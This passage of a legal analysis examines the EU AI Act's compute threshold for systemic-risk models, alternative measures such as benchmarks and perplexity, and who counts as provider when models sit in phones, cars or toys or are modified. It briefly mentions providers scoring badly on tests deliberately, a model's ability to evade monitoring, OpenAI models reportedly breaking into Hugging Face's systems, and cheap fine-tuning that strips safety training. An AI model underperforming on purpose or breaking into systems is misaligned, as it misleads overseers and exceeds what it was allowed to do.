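A third gap is that the threshold counts only the computation used in training. Reasoning models often give better answers when they reason for longer. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 100 takes about a hundred times the computation per answer, but the training total stays the same. A product company can often choose how long the model reasons, so two phones could run the same model, with the same training total, and differ noticeably in what they can do.

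It is harder to tell how fast efficiency is improving, because most available measurements combine the effects of better methods and bigger training runs. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. This acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

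*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster. The curve alone doesn't show how much of this came from better algorithms. Tenobrus, of the evaluation group METR, wrote in a personal post on X that efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). If that is right, a FLOP threshold is losing its value as a guide to capability faster than it did in the Act's first two years.

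### Other ways to draw the line

The simplest alternative is a threshold that moves with the largest training run, for example at one tenth of its compute. This would keep the tier small. In the middle scenario of its forecast, Epoch AI expects only 11 new models to be above such a threshold in 2030. The largest known run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 and a GPT-4-class model would be below it. But developers couldn't calculate the threshold themselves if a rival kept the compute of the largest run secret, so the AI Office would have to announce it, perhaps once a year. A model could also drop out of the tier just because another developer had trained a bigger one.

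Benchmarks measure capability more directly, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre has been studying how to use them. But they stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI shows this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, but GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2% two years later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no honest score can go much above 93%. A legal threshold at 85% on this test would have singled out GPT-4 in 2023 but would hardly have distinguished between leading models since. A provider can also do badly on a test deliberately, whereas understating its computing bill is much harder.

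The industry submission acknowledges that benchmarks don't yet give enough legal certainty and asks for a capability test as an optional alternative to compute. Making the test optional would benefit providers and could only reduce the number of models in the systemic-risk tier, because a company with an efficient, highly capable model would keep to the compute test, while a company with a large but mediocre one would choose the benchmarks.

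User reach, already among the Annex XIII criteria for designation, fits consumer products better than any of these. It would cover a modest model that runs on 40 million phones, but would miss a dangerous model with only 500 expert users. Nobody knows a model's reach until after its release, which is late to begin testing.

Rules can also apply to companies instead of models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI combines the two approaches. It sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Regulating companies addresses the complaint about small firms and fits the way developers now work, since most of their research compute goes into things other than the final training run. However, a small company can build a very capable model, and European legislators would have to rewrite Article 51, which classifies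 models rather than developers.

### Measuring how well a model predicts text

The newest proposal comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. The tester gives the model a text it has never seen and records the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens,

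log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability assigned to each correct token).

A model that predicts text better has a lower log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, a perfect model would score 0, and one that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These must be log-perplexities, because perplexity can't go below 1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and to stay within them until they understand their models better, but he doesn't say where the first limit should be.

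Perplexity is attractive to a regulator because it reflects better pre-training methods as well as more computation. If a developer gets the same result from half the compute, the model's FLOP total halves but its perplexity stays the same.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, reports that GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, a later reasoning model, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scores 137 against o3's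 149.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily get round the limit by adjusting training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. His third is that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. He would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

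Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than this exchange suggests, since Pachocki never proposed relying on perplexity alone. They were also discussing voluntary limits for the largest developers, not EU law. The Act's current method avoids Kaplan's first objection, because cumulative training compute includes reinforcement learning. His second objection is more serious for a regulator. Providers would have a strong incentive to make their models look worse than they are to stay below a legal threshold, and the AI Office would need its own secret test text. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, which it is very unlikely to share with competitors.

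None of these measures could fully replace compute, because compute is still the only measure that a developer can calculate before training and an inspector can check against hardware records. It would work best as a first filter, with capability tests used to decide which models above the threshold, and which unexpectedly capable ones below it, belong in the systemic-risk tier.

### What the Commission can change

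Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act. Article 51(3) gives two examples of technical change, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". More efficient hardware makes computation cheaper, so more models cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. The Commission could therefore defend raising the threshold, lowering it or leaving it unchanged.

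Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act before it can take effect, and either can extend that period by another three. An act adopted in mid-December 2026 therefore could not take effect before mid-March 2027, unless both told the Commission sooner that they would not object.

In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans at a meeting on 18 September, and that it preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law. The 2026 amendments left the threshold at 10^25 operations. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold since then.

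If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 operations, a GPT-4-class model would lose the presumption, but the Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model. For GPT-4 itself, a delegated act in force before OpenAI's August 2027 deadline could remove the presumption before OpenAI had to act on it.

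## Who owes the systemic-risk duties when the model is in another company's product?

The model's provider owes the systemic-risk duties, even when another company builds the model into its product. The provider is usually the company that trained the model. A phone, car or toy company takes on the duties if it trains a model itself, or has another firm develop one that it then launches under its own name. It can also become the provider by retraining someone else's model heavily enough. The European Commission also treats a company as the provider if it sells a product in the EU containing a model whose developer had ruled out the EU market, though the legal basis for this is weaker.

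### Why building a model in does not end the duties

Article 55 places the systemic-risk duties on providers of models and makes no exception for models inside products. Recital 97, though not binding on its own, supports this reading by applying the model rules, including those on systemic risk, to models inside AI systems. Article 3(68) defines a "downstream provider" as a company whose AI system contains a model, whether the model is its own or comes from another company under a contract. The legislators evidently expected that one company would often provide the model and another the system.

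A narrow use doesn't take a model out of the systemic-risk tier. A toy company can instruct the model in a teddy bear to talk only about animals, but the model keeps its other abilities, and its training compute doesn't change.

Leaving the duties with the developer also makes practical sense. The toy company can test what the bear tells children, but it can't reconstruct how the developer trained the model or protect weights on servers it can't access.

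### Who the provider is in each arrangement

The European Commission goes through the main arrangements in paragraphs 49 to 59 of the July 2025 text of its guidelines:

| Arrangement | Model provider |
|---|---|
| A company builds its own model into its own product | That company |
| A product company has another firm develop a model for it, then places the model on the market | The product company |
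| A supplier makes its model available to a product company in the EU | The supplier |
| A supplier makes its model available outside the EU, and the product is later sold in the EU | The supplier |
| The same, but the supplier has clearly excluded the EU | The product company |

If a German carmaker's dashboard assistant sends spoken requests through an API to a GPT-4-class model on the supplier's servers, the supplier owes the systemic-risk duties, because it placed the model on the EU market when it first offered the API there. The carmaker writes the assistant's instructions, chooses its voice and connects it to the navigation, which makes it the provider of an AI system. The supplier would probably still owe the systemic-risk duties if the carmaker bought access through a cloud company, because the Commission counts cloud services among the ways a developer can place a model on the market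 and doesn't regard a repository that merely hosts a developer's model as the provider.

Suppose a maker of smart glasses trains its own model, uses it only in its glasses, and has never offered it to anyone else. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and makes the system available, the model counts as placed on the market too. The company therefore owes the duties for both the glasses and the model. If it used more than 10^25 FLOP to train the model, it must notify the Commission, just as a company that sells access to its models would.

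If a maker of smart speakers downloads a model that another company has developed and published, and runs it on its own servers, that other company is still the provider. The Commission looks at who developed the model and placed it on the market, not whose computers run it. The speaker maker may therefore have no contract with the company that owes the duties, and no contact there to ask about them.

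A developer that supplies a model outside the EU may become a provider on the EU market without knowing it. Suppose a Californian developer licenses a model to a Japanese toy company for its toy bears and sends it the weights in Osaka. Neither mentions Europe. A year later the toy company starts selling the bears in Lyon. In the Commission's view, the model is now on the EU market and the developer is its provider. The developer should have appointed an EU representative beforehand, so it could be in breach from the first day of sales. Even a developer with no interest in Europe therefore has good reason to settle in its contracts whether customers may sell there.

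### What counts as excluding the EU

The developer can avoid becoming the provider if it has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover both distribution and use of the model there, including its use in systems intended for the EU. Saying nothing about the EU isn't enough, and neither is a licence that bars European companies from using the model but lets the Japanese company sell its bears to European families.

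An exclusion of the EU market is more believable when the developer has handed over the weights, because the developer then can't see where the bears end up. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can see requests arriving from Lyon and could block them. Article 3(10) defines making a model available as supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market" in the course of business. Regularly answering a French child's questions looks very much like supply for use in the EU, whatever the contract with the toy company provides. The Commission doesn't discuss this situation, but the AI Office would have good reason to examine the traffic as well as the contract.

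An exclusion probably also does little unless the developer has kept the model out of the EU altogether. If the Californian developer already offers the same model to French companies through an API, it has placed the model on the EU market and is its provider, and a clause in its contract with the toy company can't change that. The toy company might break its contract by selling bears in Lyon, but it wouldn't be introducing the model to the EU.

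For those models, the toy company would have to document training it didn't carry out and summarise training data it has never seen, unless the developer agreed to help with a launch it had prohibited. The open-source exemptions would hardly help even in the lower tier, because the Commission requires a free and open-source licence to allow use with very few restrictions, and one that forbids use in the EU would almost certainly not qualify. In practice, the Commission's reading amounts to a ban on these models in products for the EU.

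### Can guidelines move the duties to a product company?

The binding text supports only part of the exclusion rule. Article 3(3) defines a model provider as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The toy company arguably meets the condition of placing the model on the market, because if the developer ruled out the EU, the toy company was the first to supply the model for use there. The Commission cites the definition of "making available" to support its reading.

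But the toy company bought a licence for an existing model, so it neither developed the model nor had it developed. The Commission quotes the whole definition in its guidelines but doesn't explain how a buyer can satisfy this part of it.

A comparison with the rules for high-risk AI systems makes the difficulty worse. Article 25 expressly makes an importer, distributor or other company the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market. The Act also gives importers of those systems their own duties. Chapter V contains neither rule for general-purpose models, even though Article 25 shows that the legislators wrote a provision when they wanted to pass a provider's duties to a company further down the chain.

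The Commission bases its case on the purpose of the Act and wants all general-purpose models used in the EU to comply. Without the exclusion rule, a product company could bring in a very capable model from a developer that avoids Europe, and nobody would owe the model duties. The EU would then have the least oversight of models whose developers had made no effort to comply, which would be a strange result. EU courts interpret legislation in the light of its purpose, so they would take the argument seriously. The toy company could also have read the licence and picked another model.

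The objection still seems stronger, at least for fines. EU courts have long required a clear and unambiguous legal basis for penalties, and non-binding guidelines can't supply one. The Court of Justice can cancel or reduce any fine the Commission imposes under Chapter V. A toy company fined for failing to assess the systemic risks of a model it had merely bought would have a good chance of winning. But this is of little help to a company planning a launch, because it would first have to fight the Commission for years, and the developer could sue it for breaching the licence in the meantime.

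The usual result, in which the supplier is the provider, avoids this weakness because the supplier both developed and supplied the model, so Article 3(3) covers it directly. The Japanese example is less certain, since a developer that never thought about Europe could deny that it supplied the model for the EU market.

### Branding and models made to order

Article 3(3) defines a provider by both development and branding, so a product company doesn't become the provider just by renaming a model. If a toy company buys access to an existing model and advertises it as "BearBrain", the supplier still owes the systemic-risk duties.

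The result changes if the toy company pays a laboratory to train a language model from scratch, takes delivery and launches it as BearBrain. Under the Commission's example, the toy company is then the provider, even if its staff have never trained a model. It would need a contract that gives it the laboratory's records of chip-hours, training data and test results, because the AI Office would ask the toy company for them.

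A company that sells an unbranded model to a toy company might also argue that it never placed the model on the market under its own name, since the toy carries only the toy company's name. The Commission doesn't appear to accept this. In its supply examples, the developer is the provider as soon as it makes the model available to a product company, with no mention of a logo. That is sensible, because otherwise a developer could escape the duties by leaving its name off the product. The words "under its own name" can still have a meaning if they cover the name the developer uses with its business customers.

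Responsibility is harder to assign when a model is customised. Suppose a carmaker pays its supplier to fine-tune the supplier's existing GPT-4-class model on repair manuals and recorded conversations with drivers. The supplier remains responsible, because the Commission treats an original provider's later changes as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the result is only another version of the supplier's model. This holds even though one could argue that the carmaker is the provider because it had a model developed.

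The second reading is more convincing because the carmaker only ordered a change to an existing model. If that were enough to transfer the systemic-risk duties, a supplier could pass them on to every customer that wanted a tailored model. The Commission also considers control of the weights important in deciding who has modified a model, and a supplier that does the fine-tuning itself usually keeps that control. If the carmaker does the retraining, a separate test applies, which is whether it used more than a third of the original training compute.

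### Apple's models and Google's Gemini

Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, shows how hard these distinctions can be to apply from outside. In January, Google (2026) and Apple jointly announced a multi-year collaboration under which the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". The companies didn't disclose the price, but The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models* (2026) mentions earlier reports of about $1 billion a year.

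In June, Apple presented five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on the device, one with 3 billion parameters and the other with 20 billion, of which it uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The other three run on servers under Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a system designed to keep user data from everyone, including Apple. One server model generates images, one handles most other requests, and the most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and tasks that require tools. Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres.

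Most Europeans with an iPhone can't yet use Siri AI, Apple's new assistant. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that autumn's software would bring Siri AI to Macs and Apple's headset in the EU, but not to iPhones, iPads or watches. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms, which it said would force it to give rival assistants too much access to users' devices. A Commission spokesperson replied that Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met EU privacy and security standards, according to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*. The software came out on 14 September. In early November, mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) reported an "optimistic" outlook for the European release, though it regarded Apple's explanation as a pretext and suspected that the assistant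 wasn't finished.

The dispute does not concern the AI Act, and the delay on phones doesn't postpone the Act's duties. If Apple released Siri AI on Macs in the EU in September 2026, as planned, it also made the underlying models available there, and whoever provides those models has owed the duties since then.

#### The case for Apple

The models carry Apple's name, and Apple says it trained them. It reports that it "significantly scaled pre-training" on cloud TPUs, Google's AI chips, and then carried out supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Using Google's chips doesn't make Google the developer.

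Press accounts mostly describe Gemini as a model Apple used to train its own. According to AppleInsider's *Apple's new Foundation Models don't contain a drop of Gemini* (2026), Apple trained its models on proprietary data and then improved them through distillation from Gemini. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* likewise describes the cloud models as Apple's own, refined with data from Google's frontier models. If that is right, Apple's models are new models trained partly on Gemini's output, and Google is the provider of Gemini only.

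Apple would probably be the provider even if Google's engineers had done most of the work. The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed by someone else and launches it under its own name, as Apple would if Google built a model from scratch to Apple's order.

#### The case for Google

The January statement describes the models as "based on" Gemini, a natural phrase for an existing model that has been trained further. Apple also writes that all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before they specialised, but doesn't explain what that foundation was. If it was a set of Gemini weights, Apple modified Google's model. Google would then remain the provider unless Apple's changes were large enough to pass the Commission's compute test.

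Apple's denials don't rule out a Gemini model that Google made for Apple alone. Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, said that Apple uses none of the Gemini models that Google deploys to its customers, according to a report quoted in *Apple Foundation Models in appleOS 27* (2026) on Michael Tsai's blog. AppleInsider's openly partisan article describes four of Apple's five models as distilled, but explains only where the fifth, Cloud Pro, runs. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026), by contrast, describes all five as distilled from unspecified Gemini models.

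Apple and Google are both Californian, so Google presumably supplied Apple outside the EU. Even so, if Apple's product contained a Gemini model, Google would be the provider under the Commission's rule for such supplies unless it had clearly excluded the EU. That exclusion would be odd in a deal for software that Apple sells worldwide.

#### What would decide it

Who the provider is depends mostly on where the weights came from. If Apple trained the model from scratch in its own large pre-training run, Apple is the provider. If Apple started with Gemini's weights, the answer depends on how much compute it added. If Google adapted an existing Gemini model at Apple's request, the same difficulty arises as with the carmaker's customised model, and the contract and control of the weights matter. The AI Office can require the two companies to provide all this information.

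Based on public evidence, Apple is more likely to be the provider of all five models, though there is some doubt about Cloud Pro. Google is the provider of Gemini in any case and owes the duties for it separately.

It is unclear whether Apple owes the systemic-risk duties, because it has not given a training compute figure for any of the five models. The 3-billion-parameter model is unlikely to reach 10^25 FLOP on its own. By the usual formula, it would have to train on about 5.6 × 10^14 tokens, 37 times as many as the Swiss model Apertus used. Cloud Pro is much more likely to reach the threshold, but Apple hasn't disclosed its size. Apple may also be unable to work out the totals from its own records. If Gemini generated private training text for Apple's models, the compute Google used to generate it should count towards their totals, and Apple would have to ask Google for the figure.

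### One device, two models

Many products, such as Apple's phones, combine a small model on the device with a large one in the cloud. The small model handles simple requests quickly and without a connection, and the device sends harder ones to the large model. The Act classifies each model separately, and the two can have different providers.

Suppose a phone maker trains a model with 4 × 10^9 parameters on 10^13 tokens. The total is

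6 × (4 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP,

which puts the model above the Commission's 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models and far below the threshold for systemic risk. For harder requests, the phone uses another company's model, trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The phone maker owes the ordinary duties for the small model, the supplier owes the systemic-risk duties for the large one, and the phone maker is also the provider of the assistant that combines them.

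The compute threshold applies to each model separately. If the cloud model had taken 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the two models would total slightly more than 10^25, but neither would exceed the threshold. Compute counts towards a model's total only if it contributed to that model's capabilities, and putting two models in one phone doesn't make either more capable. Article 51 classifies the individual models, not the assistant that uses both, though the assistant may well be more capable than either.

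The small model does not count as separate from the large one if it is a compressed copy, but it probably does if the developer trained it from scratch on the large one's output.

This is why Apple's "common initial foundation" matters beyond the choice between Apple and Google. If all five models came from one large pre-training run, the Commission could treat them as a single model. If Cloud Pro is above 10^25 FLOP, the 3-billion-parameter model on the device would then be in the systemic-risk tier too. A single run seems unlikely, because models of such different sizes can't simply share a set of weights. Apple would have had to cut down or expand a common model to produce them. The phrase may only mean that the models shared training data and methods.

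### Models that never leave the company

A product company can also owe the model duties for a model that no customer uses directly. The European Commission considers a model to be placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

For example, a toy company might train a large model and use it every night to write new bedtime stories, which a toy bear downloads as audio. The family pays for the stories, so the model is essential to the service and the toy company is its provider, even though the bear contains no language model and the child never talks to one. If the company used the model only to draft memos for its own managers, Recital 97 would normally exclude it from the rules. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the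 relevant obligations, so this exclusion is doubtful if the model's training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because they keep it in-house. Her example does not involve a consumer product, but it suggests that an unreleased model can still cause harm outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI found that a model it used only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role.

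Teacher models are the most awkward case for product companies. A car company could train a model with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, use it only to teach a small model for its cars, and never release the large one. The small model might be well below the threshold. One can argue that the company still owes the systemic-risk duties for the teacher because it is essential to the product, since the small model would be much worse without it. The company would answer that it used the teacher only to develop a product, and that Article 3(63) excludes models used for research and development before they are placed on the market.

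The company's argument that it never released the teacher model fits the Act's wording better, as long as the model is used only before the cars go on sale. If the model is still used to generate training data for monthly updates, it starts to look like part of the service, and the company would be unwise to rely on that argument.

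## When does modifying a model make the product company its provider?

A product company becomes the provider of a model it modifies if the modification takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. For a GPT-4-class model, that means trillions of words of new training text and more than $10 million of computing, so hardly any phone, car or toy company will reach that threshold by adapting a supplier's model to its product. A company that does reach it takes on the systemic-risk duties for the new version. The rule is simple to apply, but it doesn't depend on what the extra training does to the model, and a company can weaken a model's safeguards with far less computation.

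### The one-third test

Recital 97 says that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when a company that does this becomes the new model's provider. Under paragraphs 60 to 71 of the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. The test applies to companies acting on their own account, not to the original provider, whose later versions remain the same model.

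Suppose a carmaker gets its own copy of a model that was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and uses 2.8 × 10^11 parameters for each token. The limit is a third of the original compute, or 7 × 10^24 FLOP. At six operations per parameter for each token, the carmaker reaches it after

(7 × 10^24) / (6 × 2.8 × 10^11) ≈ 4.2 × 10^12 tokens,

or 4.2 trillion. Ordinary adaptation comes nowhere near this:

| What the carmaker does | FLOP | Share of the original compute |
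|---|---|---|
| Writes standing instructions or connects a manual the model can search | No training | None |
| Fine-tunes on 5 million tokens | 8.4 × 10^18 | 1 part in 2.5 million |
| Fine-tunes on 1 billion tokens | 1.7 × 10^21 | 1 part in 12,500 |
| Trains on 100 billion tokens | 1.7 × 10^23 | 0.8% |
| Trains on 4.2 trillion tokens | 7.1 × 10^24 | Just over a third |

At about $16 million for 10^25 FLOP, the billion-token job costs less than $3,000 and the last one about $11 million.

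The number of parameters is a factor in both the compute for the original training and the compute for the modification, so it cancels out. In effect, the carmaker exceeds the limit if it trained the model on more than a third as much text as the developer did. The Commission made the limit relative because a given amount of new text takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed limit would have treated the same modification more strictly on a large model.

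The limit varies somewhat with the training method. Many companies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. This saves roughly a third of the arithmetic, so the carmaker could train on about 6.3 trillion tokens before reaching the limit. Reinforcement learning lowers the limit, because the compute spent on discarded attempts counts for a model with systemic risk. If the model makes four attempts at each problem and the carmaker trains on one, the limit falls to about 1.8 trillion training tokens.

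### What the company takes on

If the original model has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The carmaker must then notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties for its version, while the supplier keeps those duties for the original.

The ordinary model duties are lighter for a modifier. Under Recital 109, its documentation need only describe the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need only cover the data it added. The EU AI Office said in its April 2025 draft that this limit did not apply to the systemic-risk duties, and that the modifier would have to assess the whole modified model. The July text omits this statement, but it mentions the limit only in connection with the ordinary duties. A modifier could argue that the recital also limits the systemic-risk duties, but it would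 gain little, because nobody can tell whether new training has made a model better at cyberattacks without testing the whole model.

When the Commission published the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach the limit. Eight months later, the programming-tool company Cursor released its model Composer 2. After users spotted references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base model. Cursor's own training therefore took about three times as much compute as the base model, or about nine times the limit.

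Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026 on the same base. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share of the total at 85%, or 17 times the limit. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor had trained the base model further on a large body of code and then applied reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its own product.

If Cursor offers Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 in the EU and they count as general-purpose models, Cursor is their provider under the Commission's test. It may owe the systemic-risk duties even if Moonshot does not owe them for Kimi K2.5, because the compute used to train Kimi K2.5 counts towards the total for each Composer model. Composer 2 would exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Composer 2.5 would exceed it if Kimi K2.5 took more than 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

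### A stricter limit for companies that don't know the figure

Many product companies don't know how much compute went into their supplier's model. If a company can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the European Commission uses a fixed number instead. For an original model with systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it becomes a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

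If the carmaker knows that its supplier used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it can add up to 7 × 10^24 without becoming the provider. If it doesn't know, it becomes the provider at less than half that amount, after training on about 2 trillion tokens. Oddly, two carmakers could each add 5 × 10^24 FLOP to the same model, and only the one whose supplier hadn't disclosed its compute would owe the systemic-risk duties.

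The difference is much greater in the lower tier. A company that knows its model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train may add 3 × 10^24, while a company that doesn't know may add only about a ninetieth of that. For a model that the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk even though it is below the threshold, not knowing the figure raises the limit. If the original took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a company that knows this may add 2 × 10^24, while one that doesn't may add 3.3 × 10^24.

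The approach comes from the April draft, in which the EU AI Office proposed a third of the relevant threshold as the limit for everyone. The lower threshold was then 10^22 FLOP, so the lower limit was a tenth of what it is now. The fixed numbers make some sense as a precaution. Every model above 10^25 FLOP has a true limit above 3.3 × 10^24, so a company that stays below that number can't exceed the true limit. The rule also gives companies a reason to ask their suppliers for the training compute. But suppliers don't have to disclose it to customers, and a customer that can't get the figure is held to the stricter fixed limit.

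It is also unclear when a company "cannot estimate" the figure. Outside estimates exist for GPT-4, but they are far less precise than the 30% margin the Commission expects of a provider's own estimate. A company that knows nothing about the compute may also not know which tier the model is in, and therefore which of the two fixed numbers applies. Anyone planning to train with more than 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP should get the tier and, if possible, the compute figure from the supplier in writing.

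### When nobody has to notify

Suppose a phone maker downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold, and trains it further with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is above the threshold, but the phone maker does not become the provider, because it added only 22% of the original compute. To become the provider, it would need to add more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the original.

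The original developer doesn't have to notify either, because its own model still stands at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the phone maker wasn't acting on its behalf. Under the Commission's rules, it seems that nobody has to notify, even though the developer would have had to if it had done the same extra training itself.

The EU AI Office had anticipated this problem. Its April draft contained a second condition for original models without systemic risk, under which a modifier would owe the systemic-risk duties if the original compute and the compute it added together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, provided it knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. The Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the model's systemic risks, because neither the original developer nor the modifier would have had a duty to do so. The July text omits the condition, and the Commission did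 not explain why.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, support the omitted condition because it stops companies from avoiding the duties by splitting a model's development between them. The loophole is limited with one modifier, since the total can't go above about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP without making the modifier a provider. The loophole grows if several companies modify the model in turn, each adding a little less than a third. The guidelines don't state whether a later modifier should measure its addition against the first model or the one it received. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a University of Amsterdam study, also lists fine-tuning along the value chain as a possible way to avoid the rules.

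In some cases, the way the original model's compute is counted could make the company that modifies it a provider. For a model outside the systemic-risk tier, the Commission's definition of training compute covers only computation that directly updates the parameters. If the developer spent 4 × 10^24 of its 9 × 10^24 FLOP generating synthetic training text that it kept private, the figure for the one-third test is 5 × 10^24. The phone maker's 2 × 10^24 is then 40% of the original, which makes it the provider of the modified model. It also has to notify the Commission, because that model's cumulative total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is above the 10^25 threshold.

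Even where a modification uses less than a third of the original compute, the AI Office could argue that it makes the company a provider. Compute is only an indicator, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, describes the core test as a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Taking a model over the systemic-risk threshold could itself be such a change. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* weakens this argument by saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A phone maker that relied on that answer would have a good defence against a fine.

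The product company would have less protection in court if the judges started from the Act itself rather than the Commission's test. Sun and colleagues point out that under Recital 97 a modified model may count as a new one, and under Article 3(3) whoever develops a model and places it on the market is its provider. Neither provision sets a one-third threshold. On the other hand, Article 25 sets out when a company that modifies someone else's AI becomes its provider, but only for high-risk systems. Hacker and Holweg think the Act could be read as excluding all modifiers of general-purpose models, though they think the arguments for including some of them are much stronger. The Commission's test falls between these readings.

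### Fine-tuning on the supplier's servers

A product company often fine-tunes a model without receiving it. In the usual arrangement described in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), the company prepares its data and uploads it to the supplier, which trains the model and hosts the result on its own machines. The company pays once for the fine-tuning and again each time it uses the model.

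If a toy company uploads 50 million tokens of friendly conversations in this way, the supplier is probably the one that has modified the model. The toy company chose the conversations, but the supplier ran the training and keeps the weights. Control of the weights matters here, as it does for the carmaker's customised model, and the European Commission gives fine-tuning through an API as its example.

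The toy company isn't a model provider in either case, because 50 million tokens is far below the limit. Who counts as the modifier matters more to the supplier. If the supplier does, no one-third limit applies, and its continuous assessment of systemic risks must cover the versions it trains for customers, perhaps thousands of them. Even if the supplier never reads its customers' data, it can screen uploads, test the results and refuse to host a dangerous version, none of which is possible once a customer has downloaded the weights. Assigning the duty by who controls the weights therefore places it on the company that can act on the risk.

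### Is compute the right test?

A developer might train a model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that another company could override that training, either on purpose or as a side effect of an innocent improvement. Overriding it takes little compute in either case. Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour substantially and in unexpected ways. They conclude that one can't tell harmless modifications from dangerous ones by the size of the data set used.

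Their example is a company that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on posts from a hate forum. If the posts came to 5 million tokens, the fine-tuning would use about a millionth of the compute that the one-third test requires. So the company would not become the model's provider, and the original provider might not know about the change.

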